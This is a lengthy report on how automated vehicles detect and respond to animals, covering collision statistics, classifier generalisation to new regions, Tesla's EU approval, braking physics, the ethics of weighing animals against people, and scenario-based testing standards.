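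RSPCA Australia cites an estimate that vehicles hit at least 10 million wild animals a year in Australia, and most reported incidents involve kangaroos. In New South Wales, kangaroos were the most frequently reported mammal between 2013 and 2024, followed by wallabies, wombats and possums, according to the NSW Government's *Wildlife protection at the heart of road technology trials*. Repairs after collisions with kangaroos and wallabies cost about 28 million Australian dollars a year, and most injuries to people are minor.

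Comparable national figures for India are hard to find. The 2019 livestock census counted about 5 million stray cattle and 15 million stray dogs, which gives some idea of how often drivers encounter them but not of how often they hit them. If a motorcyclist dies after swerving to avoid a cow, the police may well attribute the death to speeding. In the Gulf, studies of Saudi police records from around 2000 found hundreds of collisions with camels a year, and doctors in the region have described severe head and neck injuries from camels landing on car roofs.

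These numbers put an Australian's chance of hitting an animal in a given year at about 60 times an American's, mostly because they count different things. The Australian figure is an estimate of animals hit, including many that leave no mark on the car, while the American figure is an estimate of insurance claims, which State Farm scales up from its own customers' claims. Drivers can't claim if they lack comprehensive cover, which is optional, or if the repair costs less than the excess.

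Swedish law requires drivers to call the police if they hit a moose, a deer or a wild boar, even if the car is undamaged, but not if they hit a hare. Finnish reindeer belong to herders, who can claim compensation from motor insurance and so have a financial reason to report nearly every death. The ranking in New South Wales comes from a state database of wildlife records, which includes dead wombats found on the verge whether or not the collision damaged a car. RSPCA Australia wants governments to set up a national database of animals hit on roads, partly to identify where collisions cluster.

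Even a perfect count of collisions is of limited use without the distance driven. On long rural routes in Australia, fleet drivers who logged their collisions around 2000 hit an average of slightly more than one kangaroo or wallaby per 100,000 kilometres. Waymo's driverless cars have had about one known animal collision per 27 million kilometres, a rate nearly 300 times lower. Software can explain little of that difference, because Waymo's routes are in cities and the count of its collisions is incomplete. The rural drivers' logs also have weaknesses. One driver reported hitting 39 kangaroos in one night, which may be an exaggeration.

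These figures also don't give the number of encounters a car would have within its ODD in a new region. The share of encounters that end in a collision probably varies by species. A moose standing in a clearing gives more warning than a kangaroo leaving long grass, so equal numbers of collisions could come from very different numbers of encounters.

### Does recognition carry over to new places?

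The best evidence on whether software can recognise animals in unfamiliar places comes from camera traps. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained classifiers on pictures from the American Southwest, then tested them at the training sites and at new sites in the same region. The species were the same, but the classifiers made roughly twice as many errors at the new sites. A camera trap photographs the same rocks and bushes every day, so a network can learn to associate a species with the scenery where it usually appears.

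Networks have improved a great deal since 2018, but *Long-tailed Species Recognition in the NACTI Wildlife Dataset* (Liu and Burghardt, 2025) reports an even larger drop. The dataset has 3.7 million camera-trap images of 48 kinds of animal from five American sites, and more than half show domestic cows. Liu and Burghardt limited each class to 100,000 images, which left 816,495, and randomly set aside a tenth of these for testing. Their best model identified 99.40% of the test images correctly.

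They then tested the same model on pictures from another North American collection, using only the nine kinds of animal that appear in both. It got 52.55% of them right. The model had trained on all nine, so none of the errors came from a class missing from its training data.

The model's accuracy varied widely by species. It recognised 87.79% of the coyotes, 77.05% of the black bears and only 21.55% of the striped skunks, and none of the 427 wild turkeys or 63 horses. Without those last two species its accuracy would have been about 61%, so they account for only part of the drop. Many of the horses in the training images were blurred or partly hidden, while the new pictures included night scenes and unusual poses.

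The first test was also too easy. Camera traps take pictures in bursts, and Liu and Burghardt point out that a random split can put nearly identical frames in both the training and test sets. Four versions of their model, each trained with a different penalty for errors, scored between 99.31% and 99.40% on the familiar data and between 48.27% and 52.55% on the new pictures. The familiar test alone would have given a developer almost no basis for choosing between them.

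As in the test on Africa's Big Five, many of these mistakes would make little difference to how a car responds. The model labelled 28 of the 63 horses as cows and another 21 as some kind of deer. It labelled one horse as a bird, which could matter if the car's planner treats birds as likely to fly off. Here too, another program had already located the animals, so the test doesn't show how many a detector would miss.

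The drop might also be smaller for cars, because a recording car passes thousands of different backgrounds, so its detector has less opportunity to memorise scenery than one trained on a few fixed cameras. But the new pictures came from the same continent and showed the same species, while a car moving from California to Australia encounters new vegetation, light and animals. Volvo's large-animal system, for example, had trouble with kangaroos after years of work on Swedish moose.

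Developers can record animals in each new region and add the recordings to the training set, which should help with the common species. New South Wales is similarly training cameras to identify kangaroos, koalas and wombats in a trial of roadside warning signs. Developers would still need test recordings from places not used in training. Otherwise, they could repeat the 99.40% result without learning how the car will perform on unfamiliar roads.

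### How an approval crosses borders

Type approval is a regulator's decision that a vehicle or system meets the required standards, which lets the manufacturer sell it without having every car inspected. In the European Union, extending an approval to another country can be much easier than getting a detector to work there. The current example is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, classes as driver assistance despite its name.

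The Netherlands approved Tesla's driver assistance system on 10 April 2026. Parts of the system conflict with existing rules, so Tesla used a procedure for new technology that required it to show that the system is at least as safe as those rules require. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), explains that such an approval is at first valid only in the country that grants it, but other member states may recognise it before the EU votes. Finland did so on 10 November, and Traficom said Tesla could start offering the system there immediately. *Finland approves Tesla driver assistance system* (Vimal, 2026) reports that Tesla first made several changes, most notably removing references to autonomous driving. The system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving.

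Nearly a dozen countries have followed the Netherlands in approving Tesla's self-driving technology, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. The European Commission postponed the deciding committee's meeting from 1 December to 15 December.

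*Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, describes more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, over 1,000 test runs, and data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe. It mentions extreme weather and a wide range of roads, but not animals. RDW withholds some details as commercially sensitive, so tests it hasn't described may have involved animals.

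By the time RDW published its explanation, customers' cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with the system "without any relevant incidents". The country has no wild moose or reindeer, so that distance provides no evidence about how the system handles either animal. Tesla's 1.8 million test kilometres provide little more evidence, wherever in Europe the company drove them. Swedes drive roughly 80 billion kilometres a year and hit a moose about once every 15 million kilometres, so an average human driver would most likely cover the whole test distance in Sweden without hitting one.

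Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's published evidence for the exemption, describes European tests in eight countries. They include over 230,000 scenario tests in six cities, each involving a road element such as a traffic light, a roundabout or a crosswalk. Tesla reports a pass rate above 99% and no safety-critical events. Cities are suitable for testing roundabouts, but tests there are unlikely to involve moose.

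Tesla has far more data from North America, where its customers drove nearly 2 billion miles with the system in 2025. It compares their collision rates with those of people driving ordinary Teslas in Europe. European drivers had fewer collisions than North American ones, but Tesla's figures for supervised driving in North America were better still. This is reasonable evidence about collisions in general but weaker evidence about animals, because a country can have safer roads overall and still have more moose on them. Some of the North American cars presumably met moose, which live in Canada and the northern United States, but an overall collision rate can't show how those encounters went.

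Tesla also acknowledges that its fleet-wide comparisons don't control for time of day, lighting or weather. Collisions with deer and moose are most common around dusk and at night. If customers use the system mostly in daylight and drive manually in the dark, the system will encounter fewer animals per mile than they do, and its collision rate will look better for that reason alone.

Nordic regulators questioned how Tesla's automated-driving system would handle moose, according to emails described in Reuters' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026). Reuters does not report an answer from Tesla or a test by any authority. The emails show that Dutch and Nordic officials worried mainly about the system's tendency to speed, its use on icy roads, and drivers getting round the features meant to stop them using their phones.

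Traficom's account of its own assessment in June covers slippery roads, overtaking on bends, speeding and sudden mistakes by the system. It doesn't mention animals, though it notes that a system based on deep learning may struggle in situations it hasn't been trained for. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, didn't ask about animals either in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (April 2026). It did ask whether the system had been tested in other member states and at night, and how RDW had verified equal safety across the EU when roads and traffic differ so much.

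The concerns about speed and ice also apply to moose. As of June, the system let a driver set a speed up to 50% above the detected limit, except on motorways, where the maximum was 120 km/h. On a road with a limit of 80 km/h, that would allow 120. Under the deer example's dry-road assumptions, a car needs about 46 metres to stop from 80 km/h and about 96 metres from 120. On ice, where it might decelerate at only 1.5 metres per second squared, it needs about 175 metres even from 80 km/h. That is much further than dipped headlamps reach, and even the best moose detector would not make up for the longer stopping distance.

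Finland could accept the system without an answer about moose because the driver is supposed to watch for them. Traficom calls the driver's monitoring and intervention the system's main means of managing risk, and spent much of its assessment on whether drivers can intervene in time. It points out that a driver whose hands are off the wheel must first find it, while it may be turning, and keep watching the road. A driver has little time to do this after seeing a moose step onto the road.

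Elon Musk told analysts in April that Tesla would seek European approval for driverless robotaxis after the supervised system. Traficom thinks self-driving vehicles may reach Finnish roads as early as 2028. These vehicles will have no driver to notice a moose or reindeer, so an authority that recognises another country's approval will need evidence that the cars can handle the animals on its own roads.

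## When should the car brake, swerve or keep going?

A driver who notices a moose still has to decide how to respond, and braking as hard as possible isn't always right. Hard braking can hurt the passengers or cause a rear-end collision, while swerving can take the car into a tree or the oncoming lane. Recognising the animal also doesn't guarantee a response. Neither the Waymo that killed a dog in San Francisco in 2023 nor its test driver braked, according to *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems*.

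### Stopping for a deer

Suppose a car is travelling at 48 mph (21.5 metres per second), the speed of the Waymo that hit a deer in Burlingame. Its brakes come on 0.3 seconds after a deer comes into view, a little faster than the half-second assumed so far, and slow it at 7 metres per second squared. The distance it needs to stop is

stopping distance = v × t + v² / 2a

where v is the speed, t the delay and a the deceleration. The car covers 6.5 metres during the delay and 33 metres while braking, or about 40 metres in all.

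If the deer steps out 25 metres ahead, only 18.5 metres are left for braking. The speed at impact is

impact speed = √(v² − 2a × 18.5)

which is about 14 metres per second (51 km/h). Faster software would help surprisingly little. With no delay at all, the car would still hit the deer at 38 km/h. If it had been travelling at 60 km/h when the deer appeared, it would have stopped just short, even with the delay.

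The table gives the impact speed for other combinations, on the same assumptions and with an animal that stays where it is.

| Speed of the car | Animal appears at 10 m | At 25 m | At 40 m | At 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| 50 km/h | 38 km/h | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| 77 km/h | 73 km/h | 51 km/h | Just stops | Stops |
| 100 km/h | 98 km/h | 84 km/h | 65 km/h | 25 km/h |

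Braking is worthwhile even when the car can't stop in time. Slowing from 77 to 51 km/h removes more than half of the car's kinetic energy. It also delays the car's arrival by almost 0.2 seconds. A deer running at 10 metres per second covers 1.8 metres in that time, about the width of a car, which could be enough for it to get clear. But the delay could also cause the car to hit a deer that would otherwise have crossed behind it.

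At 77 km/h, no software could have stopped the car in time for a deer that appeared 25 metres ahead. Only a lower speed would have prevented the collision, but slowing to 60 km/h would make a 30-kilometre trip take 30 minutes instead of 23. Berk (2024), in *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?*, quotes Shai Shalev-Shwartz, chief technology officer of the driving-software company Mobileye, as saying that the trade-off between safety and speed affects "99% of the moral questions around autonomous vehicles". That seems about right for animals, since most of the hard choices below arise only when the car is already going too fast to stop.

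### Steering round it

In theory, the car could swerve around a deer that it can't stop for. If the tyres can accelerate the car sideways at 7 metres per second squared, moving over by 2 metres takes about 0.76 seconds. The car covers 23 metres during the delay and the swerve, so it would just get past a deer standing 25 metres ahead.

The trouble is what happens next. The car is now moving sideways at more than 5 metres per second and needs as long again to straighten up, which leaves it 4 metres from where it started, in another lane or off the road. It also can't brake on the way, because tyres have a limited amount of grip to share between braking and turning. Roughly,

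braking² + turning² ≤ 7²

so a car that turns at 5 metres per second squared can brake at no more than 4.9. Any more and the tyres slide.

Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues from the physics of tyre grip that a car should brake in a straight line whenever it detects something inside its stopping distance and would hit something else if it swerved. The swerve has to be sharp, so the car may lose control, which is more dangerous on a crowded road than slowing in a straight line. To justify swerving, the software would need detailed information about what the car would hit instead, and Davnall argues that it usually can't get it. An engineer on Google's self-driving project likewise said in 2016 that the answer is "almost always 'slam on the brakes'".

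The argument covers cases in which every path ends in a collision and no other vehicle is involved. With a deer on an empty road, however, the next lane may be clear. Davnall notes that to confirm an oncoming lane is clear, the car must look much further ahead, where its sensors have lower resolution. The deer may also run in the direction the car swerves. But hitting a moose at 51 km/h could kill the people in the front seats, so swerving onto a wide, empty shoulder might be less risky. For most animals, braking in lane, perhaps with a small steering correction, is hard to improve on.

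With driver assistance, the driver can override the car's actions. The driver may also swerve by reflex while the car is braking, so the tyres must provide grip for braking and steering at the same time.

### Harm to people from braking

On a clear afternoon in December 2025, a Waymo with a passenger and no driver was travelling through Phoenix when a dog stepped into the road from the kerb on its right. According to NHTSA's *Report 30270-13372* (2025), the Waymo began slowing and moving into the rightmost lane to yield to the dog. The dog had come from that side, so the software may have been planning to pass behind it. A car following the Waymo then hit it from behind. The report gives the Waymo's speed as 9 mph. The passenger was taken to hospital with minor injuries, and the Waymo needed towing.

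Waymo doesn't mention any contact with the dog, so the manoeuvre probably saved it. The report leaves out how hard the Waymo braked and how closely the other car was following, so readers can't tell whether gentler braking would have spared both the dog and the passenger.

The size of the gap behind the car matters a great deal. Suppose a car brakes at full force from 21.5 metres per second with another car one second behind. If the second driver takes 1.2 seconds to react (Volvo's figure for human drivers) and then brakes equally hard, the second car will hit the first at about 28 km/h. If the first car slows at 4 metres per second squared instead, the driver behind can stop in time, but the first car needs 64 metres to stop rather than 40. A car that detects a deer at 70 metres can therefore avoid both hitting the deer and being hit from behind, while one that detects it at 40 metres has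 to risk one or the other. An ADS with rear-facing sensors can at least measure the gap.

Waymo's cars don't seem especially prone to being hit from behind. Other vehicles rear-end them 40% less often per mile than they rear-end human drivers in the same areas, counting only crashes serious enough to report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that if someone complained of pain but left the scene, the researchers assumed that nobody would have called the police. The count would therefore often exclude a light bump followed by a sore neck, which is a likely result of braking for an animal.

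The person behind the car may also be more exposed than anyone in it. The Washington Times (2024) reported that NHTSA opened an investigation into Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, in May 2024 after its vehicles braked suddenly and two motorcycles ran into the back of them.

Braking can injure people without any collision. Workplace-safety records obtained by the news site TechCrunch list at least 24 injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers in 2024 and 2025 from sudden braking and swerving, according to Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*. One Waymo braked so hard for children in its path that the test driver needed 175 days off work. Mogg (2026), in *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, describes another driver, in Phoenix, who missed more than 150 days after a Waymo braked for no reason anyone could explain.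 Zoox drivers reported cars braking for debris that wasn't there.

These accounts involve children and imaginary debris, but braking equally hard for a dog would put the same force on the people inside. The number of injuries is small for the distance driven. Waymo pointed to tens of millions of miles with test drivers aboard. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* notes that injuries rose as the companies tested more and that some of Waymo's happened in its depots. But test drivers, unlike a passenger looking at a phone, know that the car may brake at any moment. A passenger without a seat belt, like the one in the Burlingame car, could slide off the seat.

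### Large animals and small ones

Braking carries risks, so it makes sense to brake harder for a moose than for a chipmunk. David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, told Berk that with large animals the company prioritises "reducing injury-causing potential" for people by avoiding the animal. With small ones such as chipmunks and birds, he said, the software takes into account that braking or evasive action "can be dangerous in and of itself". This is one of the few public statements by a robotaxi company on the subject. Margines gave no weight or height at which the policy changes. Berk asks about porcupines, foxes and animals that might be pets, but the article includes no answer from Waymo.

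Volvo's driver assistance does not brake for cats because it does not detect them. Standards give little guidance on how a car should respond to animals. The US rule on automatic emergency braking that NHTSA issued in 2024 includes tests with vehicles and pedestrians but none with animals. *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems* describes a standard for personal care robots, EN ISO 13482, that classes both bystanders and animals as "safety-related objects", with no distinction by size or species.

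A threshold based on size alone would work badly. A wombat stands only 35 centimetres tall but can weigh 35 kilograms, and a low car that hits one may suffer serious damage. A crawling toddler is about as tall as a wombat. Before the software applies its policy for small animals, then, it has to be very sure that the object is an animal. Suppose it should brake hard whenever

p × H > B

where p is the probability that the object is a child, H is the harm of hitting a child, and B is the average harm done by a hard stop. If hitting a child is 100,000 times as bad as the average hard stop, which usually hurts nobody, the car should brake whenever p is above 1 in 100,000. The ratio is invented, but any plausible figure leads to a similar result. Networks often give wrong answers with high confidence, so a score of 99.9% for "squirrel" falls well short of what this rule would need. Nor can a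 car safely decide to run over an obstacle that it hasn't named.

A car can ease off the accelerator or brake gently while it collects a few more frames, then brake harder if an object it classified as a squirrel turns out to be a child. Gentle early braking barely affects the people in the car or behind it.

### How much should an animal count?

Germany was the first country to give an official answer. Its transport minister appointed 14 people, including lawyers, philosophers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, to write ethical rules for automated driving. In a dangerous situation that nobody could prevent, the seventh of their 20 rules requires the software to "accept damage to animals or property" if this prevents injury to a person (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017). The transport ministry adopted this position in a statement in August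 2017 (Insurance Journal, 2017). A 2021 German law on driverless vehicles gives human life the highest priority.

The Commission did distinguish animals from property, arguing in its report that animals are sentient and that people have a duty to protect them from harm. In its view, when nobody risks injury, protecting "highly developed" animals should always take priority over avoiding ordinary, calculable property damage. The report doesn't list these animals, but they surely include dogs and cats. An empty robotaxi with nobody behind it should therefore brake as hard as it can for a cat, and scrape its side along a wall if necessary.

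The best case for putting people first is that a company is choosing risks for others. A passenger or a motorcyclist behind the car hasn't agreed to risk a neck injury for a squirrel. Courts have taken a similar view of human drivers. *Humane Driving* (Black and Fenton, 2021) cites a 1949 Scottish case in which a driver saved a dog but bruised a passenger, and the court held that he should have killed the dog. In 1985 a British Columbia court found a driver negligent for braking to a stop for a small animal, and an earlier Nova Scotia ruling made a driver who swerved around a cat pay for the resulting property damage. Many drivers seem to agree. In a survey of American college students, also cited in *Humane Driving*, 94% said they would swerve for a child at some risk to themselves, 84% for an adult and 27% for an animal.

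Another advantage of the German rule is that it is simple. The Commission conceded that general rules fail in some cases, such as when "mere" property damage means an oil spill from a tanker, but it accepted those failures to get a rule that cars could follow.

Philosophers who want animals to count for more usually start from suffering. Coghlan and Parker (2023), in *Harm to Nonhuman Animals from AI*, summarise an argument from consistency. People think a human's suffering matters morally, even if that human's mental abilities are no greater than a dog's. If so, it is hard to explain why the dog's suffering shouldn't matter too, except by pointing to its species. Someone who accepts this can still think a human life matters far more than a dog's. Coghlan and Parker don't say exactly how much weight the dog should get, but even a small weight would rule out ignoring it.

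This argument has more force for software than for a human driver, who has a second or less to react and may be forgiven a bad choice. Davnall points out that the designers of an ADS have time to decide what the car will prioritize, so they don't have that excuse. Their decision also applies to every car they build. A quarter of those students would have swerved, which gives some support to Black and Fenton's worry that automation could leave animals worse off than they are now.

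The philosopher Peter Singer told Berk that the goal should be to minimise harm to all animals, human and nonhuman. He expects programmers to favour people and their pets, and would accept that as better than no concern for animals, but he doesn't want to leave the choice to the market. *Should a self-driving car ever run people over on purpose?*, in The Christian Science Monitor, describes an experiment that fits his prediction. People in a driving simulator had four seconds to choose whom to hit, and they spared humans over animals, and dogs over livestock and wild animals. The researchers suggested turning such choices into a "value-of-life" scale for cars. But that scale would rank dogs above sheep because people are fonder of dogs, even though a sheep presumably suffers as much from a broken leg.

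The two sides disagree more about how to treat small risks to people than about whether people matter more than animals. The Christian Science Monitor raises the case of a dog that runs into the street when avoiding it has a tiny chance of mildly injuring someone. If human safety always comes first, the car has to hit the dog. Suppose braking hard for a dog gives someone a sore neck one time in a thousand. Under a strict reading of the German rule, a thousand dogs would die to prevent one sore neck, which few people would defend. Yet a fleet that always brakes for dogs will sooner or later have a crash like the one in Phoenix, and the company will have to explain it to an injured passenger.

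Davnall, following the legal scholar Barbara Fried, compares such questions with building a stadium. Construction always carries some risk of killing a worker, but nobody frames the decision as a choice between a life and an evening's sport. People argue about how much to spend on safety. For a car, the equivalent question is how much risk of a minor injury to accept in order to spare a dog, a fox or a duck like the one an Avride car killed in Austin. Developers have to put some number on this, even if they just leave it at zero. One of the experts interviewed for *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems* saw an advantage here, since a number in software can be inspected, unlike a driver's instinct. But an inspector can't check a number that the company keeps secret, and an end-to-end network may have no single number to check. The same expert imagined a button that turns animal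 avoidance on or off, which would let an operator accept more animal deaths in exchange for faster trips.

### After the collision

Many places require a driver to stop after hitting certain animals. Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988 covers horses, cattle, donkeys, mules, sheep, pigs, goats and dogs, but not cats or wild animals. The driver must stop and either give a name and address to anyone with good reason to ask or report the accident to the police within 24 hours. New York's law includes cats, and requires the driver to look for the owner or a police officer and take reasonable steps to get the animal care. In Sweden, a driver who hits a moose or deer must call the police and mark the spot so that a hunter can track the wounded animal.

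Driver assistance leaves these duties with the person at the wheel. A robotaxi first has to detect that it has hit something, which can be difficult with a small dog because the collision barely changes the car's speed. Software could pick up the sound or the jolt and send the recording to a remote employee, who could also tell a dog from a fox, a distinction that matters under British law. The car then has to find somewhere safe to stop, because stopping in a highway lane at one in the morning could cause a worse crash.

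A person has to physically care for the animal. In November 2025 a Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, stopped on a teenage passenger's foot and stayed there until emergency workers lifted the car, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. A dog pinned under a wheel would need the same help, and a passer-by would have no driver to ask to roll forward.

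Waymo's response after one of its cars hit a dog in San Francisco that month gives some idea of how a company can take over a driver's duties. A passenger who posted about the crash had called the police and was trying to reach customer support while a crowd gathered. Newswav reports that Waymo then phoned to ask whether the passengers were all right and said it was sending staff to look for the dog's owner and offer veterinary help. New York requires roughly the same of a driver, but the help takes longer to arrive when the people responsible are across town.

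The German Commission holds that when software drives, accountability moves from the motorist to manufacturers, operators and the authorities that set the rules. Lawmakers could apply this principle by requiring the operator to stop the car, find the animal's owner and call a vet. They could also make the operator report every animal its cars are known to have hit, including the cats and foxes that British law leaves out.

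## How do scenario-based tests cover animals?

A regulator may want to check that a car brakes for moose, but waiting for moose to appear on test drives would take years. Developers therefore describe situations that a car might meet, called scenarios, and stage them on a track or in a simulator. The French transport ministry's infrastructure directorate (DGITM, 2022) expects safety demonstrations to "rely heavily" on scenarios. This approach can fail for animals if nobody writes the scenario, or if the animal in the test is too unlike a real one.

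### One animal at three levels

Researchers associated with PEGASUS, a German project on testing automated driving, popularised three levels of detail for describing test scenarios. A functional scenario is described in words, without numbers. A logical scenario has a range for each quantity. A concrete scenario has one value from each range, so a track crew or a computer can run it. The EU's rules for driverless vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), use the same terms.

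Here is a functional scenario: an animal comes out of cover beside a straight rural road and crosses in front of the car.

To create a logical scenario, engineers have to list what could vary. Many use a model that divides a traffic scene into six layers: the road; things beside it, such as fences and hedges; temporary changes, such as roadworks; everything that moves, including animals; weather and light; and digital information, such as a warning from another car about a moose. Engineers can then change the light, for example, while keeping the animal and the hedge the same.

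The ranges below are illustrative.

| Parameter | Range | Values to test |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Roe deer, wild boar, reindeer, moose, large dog | 5 |
| Size for its species | Small, average, large | 3 |
| Speed of the animal | 1–15 m/s | 6 |
| Entry angle to the road | 30–150° | 5 |
| Distance ahead on entering the lane | 10–100 m | 10 |
| Speed of the car | 30–90 km/h | 7 |
| Light | Day, dusk, night on dipped beam, night on full beam | 4 |
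| Hiding object | None, long grass, hedge, parked vehicle | 4 |

In one concrete scenario from this table, an average moose trots out from behind a hedge at 3 metres per second, at a right angle to the road, 40 metres ahead of a car doing 80 km/h at dusk. If the car responds and brakes as in the first deer example, it can't stop in time, but the moose is out of its path when the car gets there. If the moose walks at 1 metre per second instead, the car hits it at about 34 km/h. A tester who tried only fast animals, assuming they are harder to avoid, would miss this crash.

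Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 504,000 concrete scenarios. At ten minutes each, a track crew working day and night would need nearly ten years to run them. A computer simulating ten seconds of driving for each, in real time, would need 58 days, and using more computers would easily shorten that. But the table leaves out many variables. Adding a second animal that follows the first, with six possible speeds and five possible gaps, brings the total to 15 million, and adding four kinds of weather brings it to 60 million. Using finer steps, with twice as many values for each of the eight parameters in the original table, would multiply its total by 2⁸, or 256.

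### Choosing which combinations to run

Developers don't need to run every scenario, because most are uninformative. A car doing 30 km/h will stop for any animal it detects 100 metres ahead, and no car doing 90 km/h will stop within 10 metres. Developers can run a coarse set of scenarios first, then concentrate on the boundary between stopping in time and hitting the animal, where a small change in one parameter changes the result. This finds failures efficiently, but it doesn't show how often they would happen on the road, because developers deliberately pick unusual cases.

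To estimate that, a developer would draw scenarios at random, in proportion to how often they occur in real traffic. Fleets have recorded plenty of cars cutting in on motorways to base the proportions on, but for moose the developer would mostly have to guess. The parameters also depend on one another. A wild boar can't run at 15 metres per second, and reindeer are unlikely to come out from behind parked cars, so drawing each value separately would fill the test with impossible or very unlikely scenarios.

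Another approach, pairwise testing, picks a small set of scenarios in which every pair of values appears at least once. The table has ten distances and seven car speeds, so the set needs at least 70 scenarios and probably not many more. That is few enough to run on a test track. The set would catch a detector that fails on wild boar at night, but it could easily miss one that fails only on small wild boar at night in long grass.

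All of these methods sample from predefined ranges, so they can't produce a kangaroo if the table doesn't include one. The EU regulation partly addresses this problem. It calls for manufacturers to support their assumptions with evidence such as accident data, and states that the parameters of critical scenarios "shouldn't be limited to values already observed in documented data bases".

### Dangers that arise without a fault

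When Volvo's system misjudged the distance of a hopping kangaroo, the camera and software were probably working as designed. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, deals with faults such as a failed sensor or a software error. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with dangers that arise when nothing has failed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. Engineers usually call it SOTIF, for "safety of the intended functionality".

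In the standard, a triggering condition is a circumstance in a scenario that sets off such a failure. The kangaroo's hop was one, and others could include long grass that hides a deer's legs or a brown animal against a brown hedge. A triggering condition is more specific than the species of animal, because the same system might have correctly judged the distance to a kangaroo that was standing still.

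ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | A moose standing side-on in daylight, for which the car reliably stops | An animal that nobody tested but the car would handle |
| Hazardous | A hopping kangaroo, after Volvo's Australian tests | A hopping kangaroo, before them |

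Developers try to shrink both hazardous areas, known and unknown. Once they know about a hazard, they can fix the software, restrict the ODD or, with driver assistance, warn the driver. They look for unknown hazards by analysing how the sensors work, driving in new places or generating unusual scenarios. Volvo discovered its problem by driving in Australia, but it could have worked it out on paper, since the geometry of a single camera shows what happens when an animal's feet leave the ground.

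Nobody can measure the unknown hazardous area directly. A developer can only estimate its size from how often new surprises turn up, and the next section covers how many encounters that takes. Some hazards are unknown to the developer but familiar to local people. Australian drivers, for example, already know that kangaroos hop. Asking people who live and drive in a region should therefore be one of the cheapest ways to shrink this area.

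### Was the crash foreseeable and preventable?

No car can avoid every animal, so a test also needs a rule for which crashes count as failures. ISO 34502, a 2022 standard on scenario-based testing that draws heavily on work by Japanese carmakers, classifies crashes by whether they are reasonably foreseeable and whether they are preventable. The car should avoid crashes that are both foreseeable and preventable. If a crash is foreseeable but not preventable, the car should at least make it less severe.

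In this approach, engineers decide what is foreseeable largely from traffic data. For example, they record how cars cut in and test the range that covers nearly all the recorded cases. A moose on a Swedish road is foreseeable in the ordinary sense, since drivers there hit thousands a year. But collision records don't include how fast the moose were walking or how far ahead of the car they stepped out, so engineers can't use them to set ranges to test. A car should also stop for an animal that isn't foreseeable, such as an elephant in Phoenix.

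A crash is preventable if a competent and careful human driver could have avoided it. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, includes a model of such a driver. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and then 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of about 7.6 metres per second squared. At 80 km/h this driver needs about 65 metres to stop, while the ADS assumed here needs 46. If a moose stops in the lane 55 metres ahead, the model driver hits it, but the ADS can stop with 9 metres to spare. A regulator who judged crashes only by that driver would excuse the ADS for hitting the moose.

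The model driver also starts at the speed the car was already travelling. The comparison therefore leaves out whether a careful person would have slowed down before the animal appeared, as some would at dusk on a road with moose warning signs. Waymo's simulation of an attentive driver, run after its car killed a dog, has the same limitation.

ISO 34502 was written for limited-access highways, which often have fences to keep animals out. It doesn't cover cats in San Francisco, although a regulator could still apply the same two questions there.

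### The UN regulation

The first worldwide rules for driverless cars are nearly in force. A UN forum on vehicle standards adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as common safety requirements with a shared method of validation. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries bound by the underlying agreement six months to object. UN Regulation No. 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

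A parallel text covers countries with a different approval system, such as the United States. The law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), quotes a duty to "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to" the driving task. That duty would cover a moose, though it doesn't mention one. Sidley also points out that the text contains no quantitative performance requirements, so it sets no minimum distance at which the car must detect the animal. In March, Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring after approval than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session reports on the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs (*Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026).

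In May, Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with how AI affects animals, proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". The experts noted that the draft already treated animals as relevant to driving, and that one of its tables described animal behaviour in as much detail as the behaviour of pedestrians and cyclists. Some objected that the new definition might require cars to respond to insects. The experts postponed the decision to a meeting in July.

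The objection is fair, since a definition applies wherever the term appears, but adding a minimum size or a reference to what is relevant in the ODD would resolve it. The definition matters because rules of this kind typically measure safety by the risk to people in the car and to other road users. If animals don't count as road users, a manufacturer has to consider them only when hitting or avoiding one would endanger a person.

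Three further proposals would add animals to the guidance that explains the regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, one would interpret "other road user" to cover "sentient entities" that can't be expected to follow traffic rules, "such as children and animals". Another would add animals to the guidance's examples of what a car may meet in test scenarios. The third, according to GlobalAutoRegs, would list animals and children among safety-relevant objects, including those "under the vehicle carriage", as KitKat was.

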